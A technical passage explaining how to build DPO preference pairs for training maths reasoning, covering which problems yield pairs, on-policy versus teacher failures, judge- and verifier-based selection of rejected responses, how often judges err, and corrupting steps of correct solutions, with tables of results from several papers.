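The cap stops a few problems from dominating the data. If $k$ of the $N$ solutions are right, there are $k(N-k)$ possible pairs. Eight solutions give 16 pairs if four are right but only 7 if one is right, and those 7 all share the same chosen response. At step 4, developers often pick the failures at random, though they can use a judge's scores instead.

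### Which problems yield a pair

A problem yields a pair only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled solution is right. If the samples are independent, all $N$ are right with probability $p^N$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one pair})=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of a right solution, $p$ | Yield with 8 samples | Yield with 30 samples |
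|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.9% | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 14.9% | 45.5% |

With eight samples, the hardest and easiest problems in the table drop out about 85% of the time. GRPO gets no training signal in these cases either, because when every solution in a group has the same score, none is above or below the group's average.

The yield also changes between rounds. As the model improves, hard problems move to the middle and middle problems move to the easy end, where failures are scarce. Raising the temperature produces more failures, but some will be mistakes that the model rarely makes at its normal setting. At the hard end, the developer can add a reference solution to the correct responses. A problem then needs only one failure, so with $p=0.02$ the yield rises from 14.9% to nearly 100%, but the chosen response is one that the model didn't write.

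### The 2024 experiments

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and added the human-written solution to the correct ones. They then formed up to 10 pairs per problem by going through the lists of correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, restarting whichever list ran out first. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They trained for four rounds and raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two, hoping to get enough incorrect solutions.

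ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had no reference solutions to add. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because by then the model got many questions right every time.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO, one round | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
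| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both maths tests, and adding the likelihood term made up the difference. Pang and colleagues divided that term by the number of tokens in the response, which makes it much weaker. For a 200-token solution with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the term multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by 0.005, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. It exceeds DPO's multiplier only when the margin reaches about 3, by which point the pair has almost stopped contributing to the DPO gradient.

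The rejected responses also mattered. SFT on the chosen responses raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much, whereas DPO with the likelihood term widened the gap between the two probabilities. A second round with new samples from the updated model raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines why fresh samples help. The experiments used toy problems with known rewards, in which a small policy writes ten tokens, and language-model tasks that rewarded responses of a certain length. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and performed better in the end than DPO on a fixed dataset. It also outperformed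 PPO, a standard RL algorithm. When the reward favoured responses of average length, all the methods performed about equally. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh sampling and making bad responses less likely complement each other, because sampling covers more of the possible responses and training against bad ones gives a stronger signal about each batch.

If this carries over to maths, fresh samples should matter most on problems that the model seldom solves, which are also the ones that yield the fewest pairs. The fixed data in the toy problems came from the starting model too, so the comparison is between new and old samples from one model and provides little evidence about failed responses from other sources.

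Later work on general alignment found that on-policy data isn't always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2026) reports that on-policy data was 3 times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that models benefit from diverse data at first and from high-quality data later.

### Stronger base models

By 2025, researchers could apply the procedure to much better models. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem, randomly picked one right and one wrong, and ran a single round of plain DPO. Average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 56.7% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama 3.1 8B barely improved, from 25.4% to 25.7%. When reward models chose the pairs instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 62.2% and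 64.0%, so choosing at random lowered its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Most of the gain seems to be in reliability. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH with one answer per problem rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88%. That share also barely changed on two of the other three tests, but rose from 35% to 41% on Minerva Math. The share may have changed little on most tests because, as the yield formula shows, problems that the model never solves contribute no pairs.

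Tu and colleagues think Llama failed to improve because it lacks behaviors, such as reflection and backtracking, for training to strengthen. A shortage of pairs is less likely to be the cause, since Llama solved 48% of MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts and was probably rarely right all eight times. Oh and colleagues also saw almost no gain from training a smaller Llama model with DPO on its own samples. But the method can work on Llama models, as the Llama-2 results show.

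For a comparison with RL, Tu's group ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally 1.2. The RL runs in the table used the same problems and starting model:

| Method | Average on five maths tests | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | n/a |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 | 4 A800 GPUs, under a day |
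| RL, SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8 | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days |
| RL, PURE-VR | 47.7 | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day |

DPO matched RL here with much less compute. The ranking among the three means little because two of the tests are so small. DPO's five-point lead over SimpleRL-Zero on AMC23 is two problems out of 40, and it trails by two out of 30 on AIME 2024. Sampling took most of DPO's time, at 2 to 2.5 hours per round compared with one hour for training. Tu and colleagues still expect RL to do better over long training runs, because DPO explores less.

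### A teacher's failures

The same check works on solutions from another model. Developers who distil a strong model train a smaller one on its solutions, and they normally throw away those with wrong answers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) kept them in *Harnessing Negative Signals*. Their data came from Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct traces with SFT, then on 53,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem. The incorrect traces are off-policy because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, not the model being trained.

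DPO worked, but it needed careful tuning. With $\beta=0.001$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy on MATH peaked at about 81% and then collapsed, as the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected traces fell sharply. Training was more stable with higher values of $\beta$, but accuracy peaked lower. Trace length may be part of the reason. If each token of a 5,000-token rejected trace loses 0.01 in log-probability, the whole trace loses 50. With $\beta=0.1$, that alone adds 5 to the margin and nearly eliminates the pair's gradient, whereas with $\beta=0.001$ it adds only 0.05.

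Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a loss called REDI, which has no reference model and no fading weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REDI}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With $\alpha=0$ the loss is SFT on the chosen traces, and with $\alpha=1$ it pushes equally hard toward the chosen trace and away from the rejected one. The best setting tested, $\alpha=0.8$, weakened the push away from the rejected trace just enough to prevent the collapse at the higher learning rate.

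| Training, starting from three epochs of SFT | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 |
| DPO, tuned | 47.2 |
| REDI, $\alpha=1$ | 47.7 |
| REDI, $\alpha=0.8$ | 48.3 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so REDI's lead over DPO is probably real for these checkpoints but small. Xu's group also tuned the methods on MATH, one of the five tests. The evidence for using failures at all is stronger, because SFT alone levelled off after about five epochs at an average of 45.8, and REDI raised that model's average to 49.5. The experiment didn't include a run with the student's own failures, so it can't show whether the teacher's are better or worse.

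### What the final answer misses

An outcome checker can pass a solution with bad reasoning if its final answer is right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model solves 5% of such questions and guesses on the rest, about 29% of its answers will be right, and more than four in five of those will be lucky guesses. These solutions become chosen responses, so DPO trains the model towards their reasoning. Pang and colleagues recognised this risk on ARC and still saw gains, but their model was right 78% of the time before training, so lucky guesses probably made up a much smaller share of its correct answers.

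Yes-or-no judgements are even easier to guess. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone screen had worked. The last stage of training used DPO on the model's own right and wrong responses. Each response includes a written rationale, but is chosen or rejected only by whether its verdict is correct.

The check can also reject a solution for a single error. Suppose the model writes "6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. 27 ÷ 3 = 8 bags." The first two steps are right, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole response. If the chosen response opens with the same steps, the effects on those steps cancel. But a separately sampled solution often has different wording, so DPO makes the correct steps less likely along with the error. Using several pairs per problem reduces this effect, because steps that appear equally often in right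 and wrong solutions are pushed both up and down.

The checker can also reject correct solutions, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". These mistakes matter most on easy problems. Suppose a checker fails 2% of correct solutions and never passes an incorrect one. If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the rejected responses are actually correct. That share rises to 15% if the model is right 90% of the time, and to about half if it is right 98% of the time. As the model improves over more rounds of training, its rejected responses therefore become less reliable as well as scarcer.

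Xu and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if both a language model and a program called Math-Verify passed it. This made incorrect traces less likely to be chosen, but any trace the checkers disagreed on counted as incorrect and could become a rejected response, even if it was actually correct. Discarding the disputed traces would have been safer.

### Failures that would be right for another prompt

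In the baker problem, 24 bags would be the right answer if the baker sold nothing, so the solution "72 ÷ 3 = 24" is wrong only because the prompt says she sells some. DPO conditions on the prompt, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so lowering a response's probability under one prompt can also lower it under others.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, measured this on instruction following. A typical failure in their data is a good answer with three bullet points where the prompt asked for two. They had the model correct its failures and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,443 pairs, with the correction chosen and the failure rejected. For each of 146 held-out pairs, they had a stronger model write a new prompt that the failed response satisfied. The failed response should be preferred under the new prompt, but DPO had raised its probability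 relative to the correction's in only 6.8% of cases. In nearly all the rest, the model had learned to disfavour the failed response even where it was right.

Their remedy adds reverse pairs, in which the failed response is chosen under the new prompt. Adding 282 reverse pairs raised the figure to 62.3%, and the model still ranked almost every pair correctly under the original prompts. Repeating 282 of the ordinary pairs instead left the figure at 6.8%. On a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, third-turn accuracy was 69.5% before DPO, 66.1% after ordinary DPO, and 70.5% after DPO with reverse pairs.

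It is unclear how much this matters for maths. Wang and colleagues sensibly excluded mathematical and logical errors from the reverse pairs, since a faulty subtraction is wrong under any honest prompt. Ordinary DPO lowered their model's MATH score only slightly, from 94.8% to 94.0%. The problem is more likely to affect errors that come from misreading the question, such as forgetting the baker's sale. A developer could turn these into reverse pairs by rewriting the problem, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

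### Acknowledging errors

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, found that training a model on its own failures made it worse at spotting them. They sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it with DPO to prefer right solutions to wrong ones. They then had the model solve test problems and judge whether its own answers were correct.

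After training, the model's accuracy on 350 test problems rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of its wrong answers that it acknowledged as wrong fell from 67.8% (40 of 59) to 44.7% (21 of 47). The samples are small, though the fall in acknowledged errors is better supported than the accuracy gain, which is 12 problems and could be chance.

Training may have removed the errors that were easiest to spot, but that would explain only part of the fall. If DPO had only fixed 12 errors that the model used to catch, the model would still have caught 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes the model more confident in whatever it writes. They also trained a separate copy of the model to prefer correct verdicts on candidate answers. This copy wrongly rejected 4.3% of correct answers, down from 13.4% before training, but it flagged only 19 of its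 own 41 errors.

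## Selecting rejected responses with a judge or verifier

A judge can give different scores to responses that an outcome checker simply marks wrong, but the developer still needs a rule for using those scores to choose the rejected response. Choosing the response with the lowest score works poorly when there are many samples. Judges also make enough mistakes on mathematics that it matters which decisions the developer leaves to them.

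### Selection rules

Judges score solutions in different ways. A reward model outputs a number for each solution. A language model can grade a solution directly, or compare solutions in pairs and score each by the share of comparisons it wins. A verifier checks for specific faults, often with the help of ordinary programs.

Suppose the pool for the baker's problem contains these failures, with invented scores:

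| Failed solution | Judge's score | Model's confidence in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls 12 12 tray of the 45 bags bags 6. | 0.02 | 5% |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 ÷ 3 = 24 bags. | 0.45 | 60% |
| 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. 27 − 3 = 24 bags. | 0.80 | 90% |

Choosing the response with the lowest score selects the garbled answer. Choosing one with a middling score, say 0.3 to 0.7, selects the solution that forgets the sale. A developer can also choose a solution that the model is confident about but in which a verifier can locate a flaw. This selects the last solution, which is both a near miss and a hard case in the vision researchers' sense.

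### The worst of many samples

A common recipe samples five responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tried to improve on it by sampling more responses. They trained models for general chat on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but it fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

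To find a better rule, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and took the highest and lowest rewards, plus the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven points give 21 possible pairs. They trained four models on each, and the best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean. A repeat with 400 samples gave these results when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one:

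| Reward of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 |

Rejected responses that scored anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well, and performance dropped on either side of that range.

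Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at the bottom to overfitting, which is consistent with pairs of the best and worst responses reaching the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. Their mathematical argument is weaker. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and conclude that a wide gap flattens the loss, but the actual DPO loss doesn't include those scores, and every pair starts with the same loss of $\log 2$. The reward model's mistakes could also cause the drop. If it badly underrates 1% of good responses, 400 samples will contain about four of them, and choosing the lowest-scoring sample is likely to pick one.

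Their practical recipe takes the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed rewards, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. Drawing more samples generally helped with this recipe.

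The rule doesn't carry over directly to maths. If a checker scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and the model is right half the time, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Two standard deviations below the mean is then −0.5, which no solution can score. A developer would have to apply the rule to the wrong answers alone, which Xiao and colleagues didn't test. Their models scored between 75.2% and 77.3% on GSM8K, up from 75.1% before training, with no clear trend as the number of samples grew. In Tu and colleagues' maths experiment, training on pairs picked by reward models also worked little better than training on random pairs.

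### MathVerifier

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) uses a maths verifier called MathVerifier, which compares a solution with a reference solution and gives it six error scores. A small embedding model measures how close the steps are in meaning, and an alignment algorithm finds missing and extra steps. A classifier looks for contradictions between steps, and a computer algebra program checks the formulas. Weighted sums of the scores give an overall "wrongness" and an "absurdity" that ignores the final answer and the numbers.

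In their worked example, John buys four notebooks at \$3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a \$20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds a total of \$10.80, then subtracts \$12 from \$20 and answers \$8. It gets these scores:

| Error score | What raises it | Weight in wrongness | Weight in absurdity | Notebook solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | It disagrees with the reference | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
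| Logic | A step contradicts the problem or an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Formulas and numbers | A wrong formula or, less heavily, an arithmetic slip | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Meaning | Steps drift from the reference solution | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Structure | Steps are missing or redundant | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Order | Steps come in an implausible order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The sums come to 0.37 for wrongness and 0.17 for absurdity.

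Lu and colleagues started with about 600,000 reasoning traces and filtered them in stages:

1. Removing empty, truncated or nonsensical traces left about 520,000.
2. Removing traces with a right answer and all six scores below 0.05 left about 380,000.
3. Removing traces with wrongness above 0.9 and absurdity above 0.8 left about 280,000.
4. Keeping pairs whose rejected response had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7, and at least one raised structural or logical score, left about 10,000 pairs.

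The last stage can exclude a solution whose only fault is one arithmetic slip. The wrong final answer contributes only 0.25, which can leave the solution below the 0.3 cutoff, and its structural and logical scores are not raised either. The baker's altered copy, with 33 in place of 27, would probably be excluded. MathVerifier's hard negatives are therefore solutions with flawed reasoning rather than correct solutions with one number changed.

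Each surviving pair also gets a weight in the loss. Let $q$ be the wrongness, $c$ the model's confidence in the final answer, and $p$ the perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the whole trace. The raw weight is

$$w_{\mathrm{raw}}=q+(1-c)+\frac{p}{100}$$

Lu and colleagues divide this by its average over the batch, $\bar w_{\mathrm{raw}}$, pull the result towards 1, and limit it to the range from 0.5 to 2. For a batch of $B$ pairs, where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss on pair $i$, training minimises

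$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(1+0.3\left(\frac{w_{\mathrm{raw},i}}{\bar w_{\mathrm{raw}}}-1\right),\ 0.5,\ 2\right)$$

The method selects failures that the model is confident about, but it gives more weight to pairs where confidence is lower. The weights have little influence, however. If two pairs in a batch have raw weights of 1.05 and 2.2, their final weights are 0.89 and 1.11, and no weight can fall below 0.7.

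The comparison used three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The control runs drew random pairs from the pool by final answer alone and weighted them equally. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs with random pairs and three with hard negatives:

| Model and test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 |
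| Instruct, GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions, MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions, GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| Math-Instruct, MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Math-Instruct, GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

Hard negatives outperformed random pairs in all six comparisons, by much more than the spread between runs. Selection and weighting changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the gain, though selection is more likely because the weights had a narrow range. Even if selection was the cause, the gain may have come from excluding bad traces rather than from using hard negatives. The random pairs seem to have come from the unfiltered pool, in which about 13% of the traces were empty, truncated or nonsensical. Those traces can be removed without a verifier, but no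 run tested that step alone.

Lu and colleagues instead attribute the drop in MATH scores from random pairs to labels based on final answers alone, which don't reflect how good the reasoning is. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, provide some indirect support. Their model, trained with RL rather than DPO, learned best from traces in which a judge had approved every step, whether or not the final answer was right.

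The traces also came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the rejected responses weren't necessarily mistakes that the smaller models would make. (Lu and colleagues write in one passage that the fine-tuned small model sampled the solutions, but in their discussion they leave that for future work.) Using the larger model's traces doesn't bias the comparison, since the control runs drew on the same pool, but it leaves MathVerifier untested on a model's own failures.

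### A model that judges itself

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) compared random pairs of a model's own solutions with pairs selected using the model as judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of six to ten numbers, each six to ten digits long. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions and then compared them two at a time. The self-judged pairs matched the correct solution that won the most comparisons with the incorrect one that won the fewest, while the random pairs matched any correct solution with any incorrect one.

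| Training | Right on one attempt (pass@1) | Right at least once in eight (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| SFT on right solutions | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| DPO, random pairs | 29.6 | 60.5 |
| DPO, self-judged pairs | 34.9 | 62.0 |

Selecting pairs with a judge raised pass@1 by 5.4 points over random pairs. The judge picked both the chosen and the rejected responses, so some of that gain may come from improvements in the chosen ones. With random pairs, accuracy stopped improving halfway through training even though the margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing.

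SFT scored 5 points lower than self-judged DPO on pass@1 but 11 points higher on pass@8. Hiss and colleagues suggest that SFT preserves variety because it trains on all the correct solutions equally. If a developer plans to sample many answers and check them, or to run RL afterwards, the gain in pass@8 may matter more than the loss in pass@1. A different loss function, which ranks all eight solutions and adds an SFT term for the best one, avoided this trade-off, with a pass@1 of 39.8 and a pass@8 of 77.5.

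The same judge did badly on GSM8K. Hiss and colleagues used only problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, so the judge had to rank correct solutions by quality. Its rankings correlated negatively on average with those of a stronger judge, Qwen3-30B (rank correlation −0.20). DPO on the self-judge's pairs raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 75.5% for the stronger judge's pairs and 67.7% for random ones. Training on the self-judge's scores with the ranking loss reduced accuracy to 55.4%.

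A noisy judge also changes the best setting for $\beta$. Self-judged DPO on easier sums that the model always solved lowered pass@1 on the harder test problems from 10.6% to 5.1% with the usual $\beta=0.1$, but raised it to 13.6% with $\beta=5$.

### Best and worst of N in a large model

Ant Group used the lowest-score rule on reasoning problems when training Ling, its family of open models with up to 290 billion parameters (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). It kept problems that the model solved about 20% to 60% of the time and sampled $N$ solutions to each. A reward model's highest-scoring solution became the chosen response and its lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Ant Group also added the likelihood term with a multiplier of 0.05.

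The success range guarantees plenty of failures, so the worst solution comes from a larger set of bad ones than on an easy problem. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this is safe when $N$ is small and risky when it is large, but the Ling report doesn't give $N$. It does report that repeating prompts with extra responses, sampled at different temperatures, slightly lowered performance.

After this stage the model had trouble following formatting instructions, so the developers ran another round of DPO on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting. They masked everything except the formatting tokens out of the loss, which kept DPO from penalising sound reasoning in the rejected response.

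| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After formatting DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| Minerva Math | 40.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| GaoKao (Chinese college entrance exam) | 51.7 | 57.1 | 63.7 |

The tests had formatting requirements, so some of the gains probably come from presentation. The report doesn't compare training on the worst failures with training on random ones, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's choices helped. The mask works only because the two responses share their reasoning. Protecting the good steps in an ordinary failed solution would require a judge that can reliably find where the reasoning goes wrong.

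### How often judges are wrong

A judge can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and judges differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same test accepted no wrong solutions and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

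Judging is much easier with a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models that saw a reference answer or solution, and the best agreed with an outcome checker on 92% to 97% of maths solutions. This mostly measures whether a judge can match final answers, which a program already does well. It is little evidence of whether the same judge could choose between two incorrect solutions by reading their steps.

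A judge's error rates also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to hard problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest problems. A judge that works well in the first round of DPO may therefore do much worse a few rounds later.

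Proofs are harder to judge because there is no final answer to check. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 had critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed this. Laddha and colleagues also gained little from voting. Their best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Adding judges doesn't help much because they tend to make the same mistakes.

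Many of these mistakes favour solutions that look right. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 often treated fatal gaps as minor omissions and gave too much credit to wrong arguments written in sophisticated language. It also made the most errors on solutions written by o3 itself, which suggests that models may be poor judges of their own work. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) was to prove a false statement about algebra. Solvers invented false facts to complete the proof, and nearly all the leading judges scored these proofs at least 0.9 out of 1. On another faulty problem, judges marked down solvers that found a counterexample.

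Judges do worst on mistakes made by people. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four leading models grade 224 answers from real high-school exams against a detailed marking scheme. The same models also graded 224 language-model solutions to the same problems.

| Judge | Exact score, student work | Off by two points or more, student work | Exact score, model-written work | Off by two points or more, model-written work |
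|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

Two human graders gave the same score to 82% of 50 sampled student answers and never differed by two points. Mao and colleagues examined 64 of Gemini's large errors and found that the most common problem was giving partial credit for reasoning the answer didn't contain. Rewriting difficult answers in a tidier style fixed few of the errors. The model-written columns are more relevant to DPO, since rejected responses normally come from models. In those columns, the best judge was still off by two points or more on one solution in eight. Newer judges may do better, but a developer should check a sample by hand before relying on one.

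### One mistake in the baker's problem

Suppose a developer has no answer key and uses a judge to decide which solutions are correct. The judge makes the same subtraction error as the baker's altered solution, so it accepts the answer of 11 bags and rejects the correct answer of 9. The wrong solution becomes the chosen response and the correct one becomes the rejected response. Where the two solutions first differ, the DPO update then raises the logit of 33 and lowers that of 27, which trains the model to subtract wrongly.

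If such swaps are occasional and random, correct pairs outweigh them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of swapped labels for one comparison. The average loss is then

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(M)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-M)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(M)=1-\varepsilon$, or $M=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 10% of labels swapped, the margin settles at about 2.2 and still favours the right solution. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, $\varepsilon$ is 1 for that comparison and nothing opposes the wrong lesson. A model judging itself is especially exposed to this, because it may accept precisely the errors that it tends to make. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction in RL, where random errors mostly slow learning and errors that the model can exploit may make training collapse.

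Complete reversals are less common than pairs with no right–wrong contrast. Suppose the judge accepts 33.6% of wrong solutions and refuses 16.2% of right ones, as in the MATH example, and the developer randomly pairs accepted solutions with refused ones. If errors are independent, the pairs break down as follows:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
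|---|---|---|
| Right chosen, wrong rejected | 57% | 30% |
| Both right | 14% | 66% |
| Both wrong | 23% | 1% |
| Wrong chosen, right rejected | 6% | 3% |

For the stronger model, more than two thirds of the rejected responses are correct solutions that the judge refused.

An answer key prevents most of this damage. If the outcome checker decides which solutions are correct and the judge only ranks the incorrect ones, the judge can't swap the 9-bag and 11-bag solutions. At worst, it picks a less useful incorrect solution. Checkers also mark some correct answers wrong, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) proposes having a language model recheck any answer that a rule-based checker marks wrong. For DPO, discarding the disputed solutions is again the safer choice.

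A judge can also screen the chosen responses for faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 problems that a weaker model had solved only through faulty reasoning. Of the solutions with correct final answers, 4 of 29 from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini had faulty reasoning. These rates should be lower on typical problems, because the test problems were selected for this difficulty.

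## Placing an error at a chosen step

A judge often misses the mistake in a failed solution, but a developer who creates the mistake on purpose can decide where it goes. The developer can edit a correct solution, or keep its opening and sample new endings until one is wrong. Most of these methods date from 2024, when open models still made many arithmetic mistakes. Later results suggest that choosing the right step for the preferred and rejected responses to differ on matters more than writing a clever error.

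### Editing a correct solution

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used a very crude edit, replacing every digit in a step with a random one. They split the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into roughly 34,000 steps. Each prompt contained the problem and the preceding steps. The chosen response was the next step as written, and the rejected response was the altered copy. They redrew any copy identical to the original and dropped steps without digits. In the baker's problem, "72 − 45 = 27 left" might become "18 − 93 = 60 left".

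A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so all four digits of 72 and 45 stay the same in only one copy in 10,000. Nearly every rejected step therefore miscopies a number before the subtraction, a mistake that a competent model rarely makes.

The other scheme asked a weaker model for the next step. Some of its steps turned out to be valid, and a version of DPO designed for noisy labels didn't help, so Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in these steps too. They trained Falcon2-11B and tested it on GSM8K, on AQuA (algebra questions with five options) and on the ARC science questions:

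| Rejected next step | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Correct step with random digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Step from Gemma-2B, random digits | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
| Step from Llama-7B, random digits | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| Step from the DPO-trained Falcon2-11B, random digits | 55.7 | 33.5 | 76.3 |
| Three corrupted copies of each correct step | 59.3 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
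| Three steps from Gemma-2B, random digits | 51.4 | 35.0 | 76.5 |

With one rejected step per chosen step, training on the edited copies solved 37 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than training on the best weak model's steps. Using Gemma-2B's steps lowered accuracy on GSM8K, and using three per chosen step lowered it further. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so differences of a few points on it mean little. The experiment is also a poor test of a weak model's real mistakes, because the numbers in the weak models' steps were random too. But it shows that an unrealistic rejected step can be useful, at least for a model that solved about half of GSM8K.

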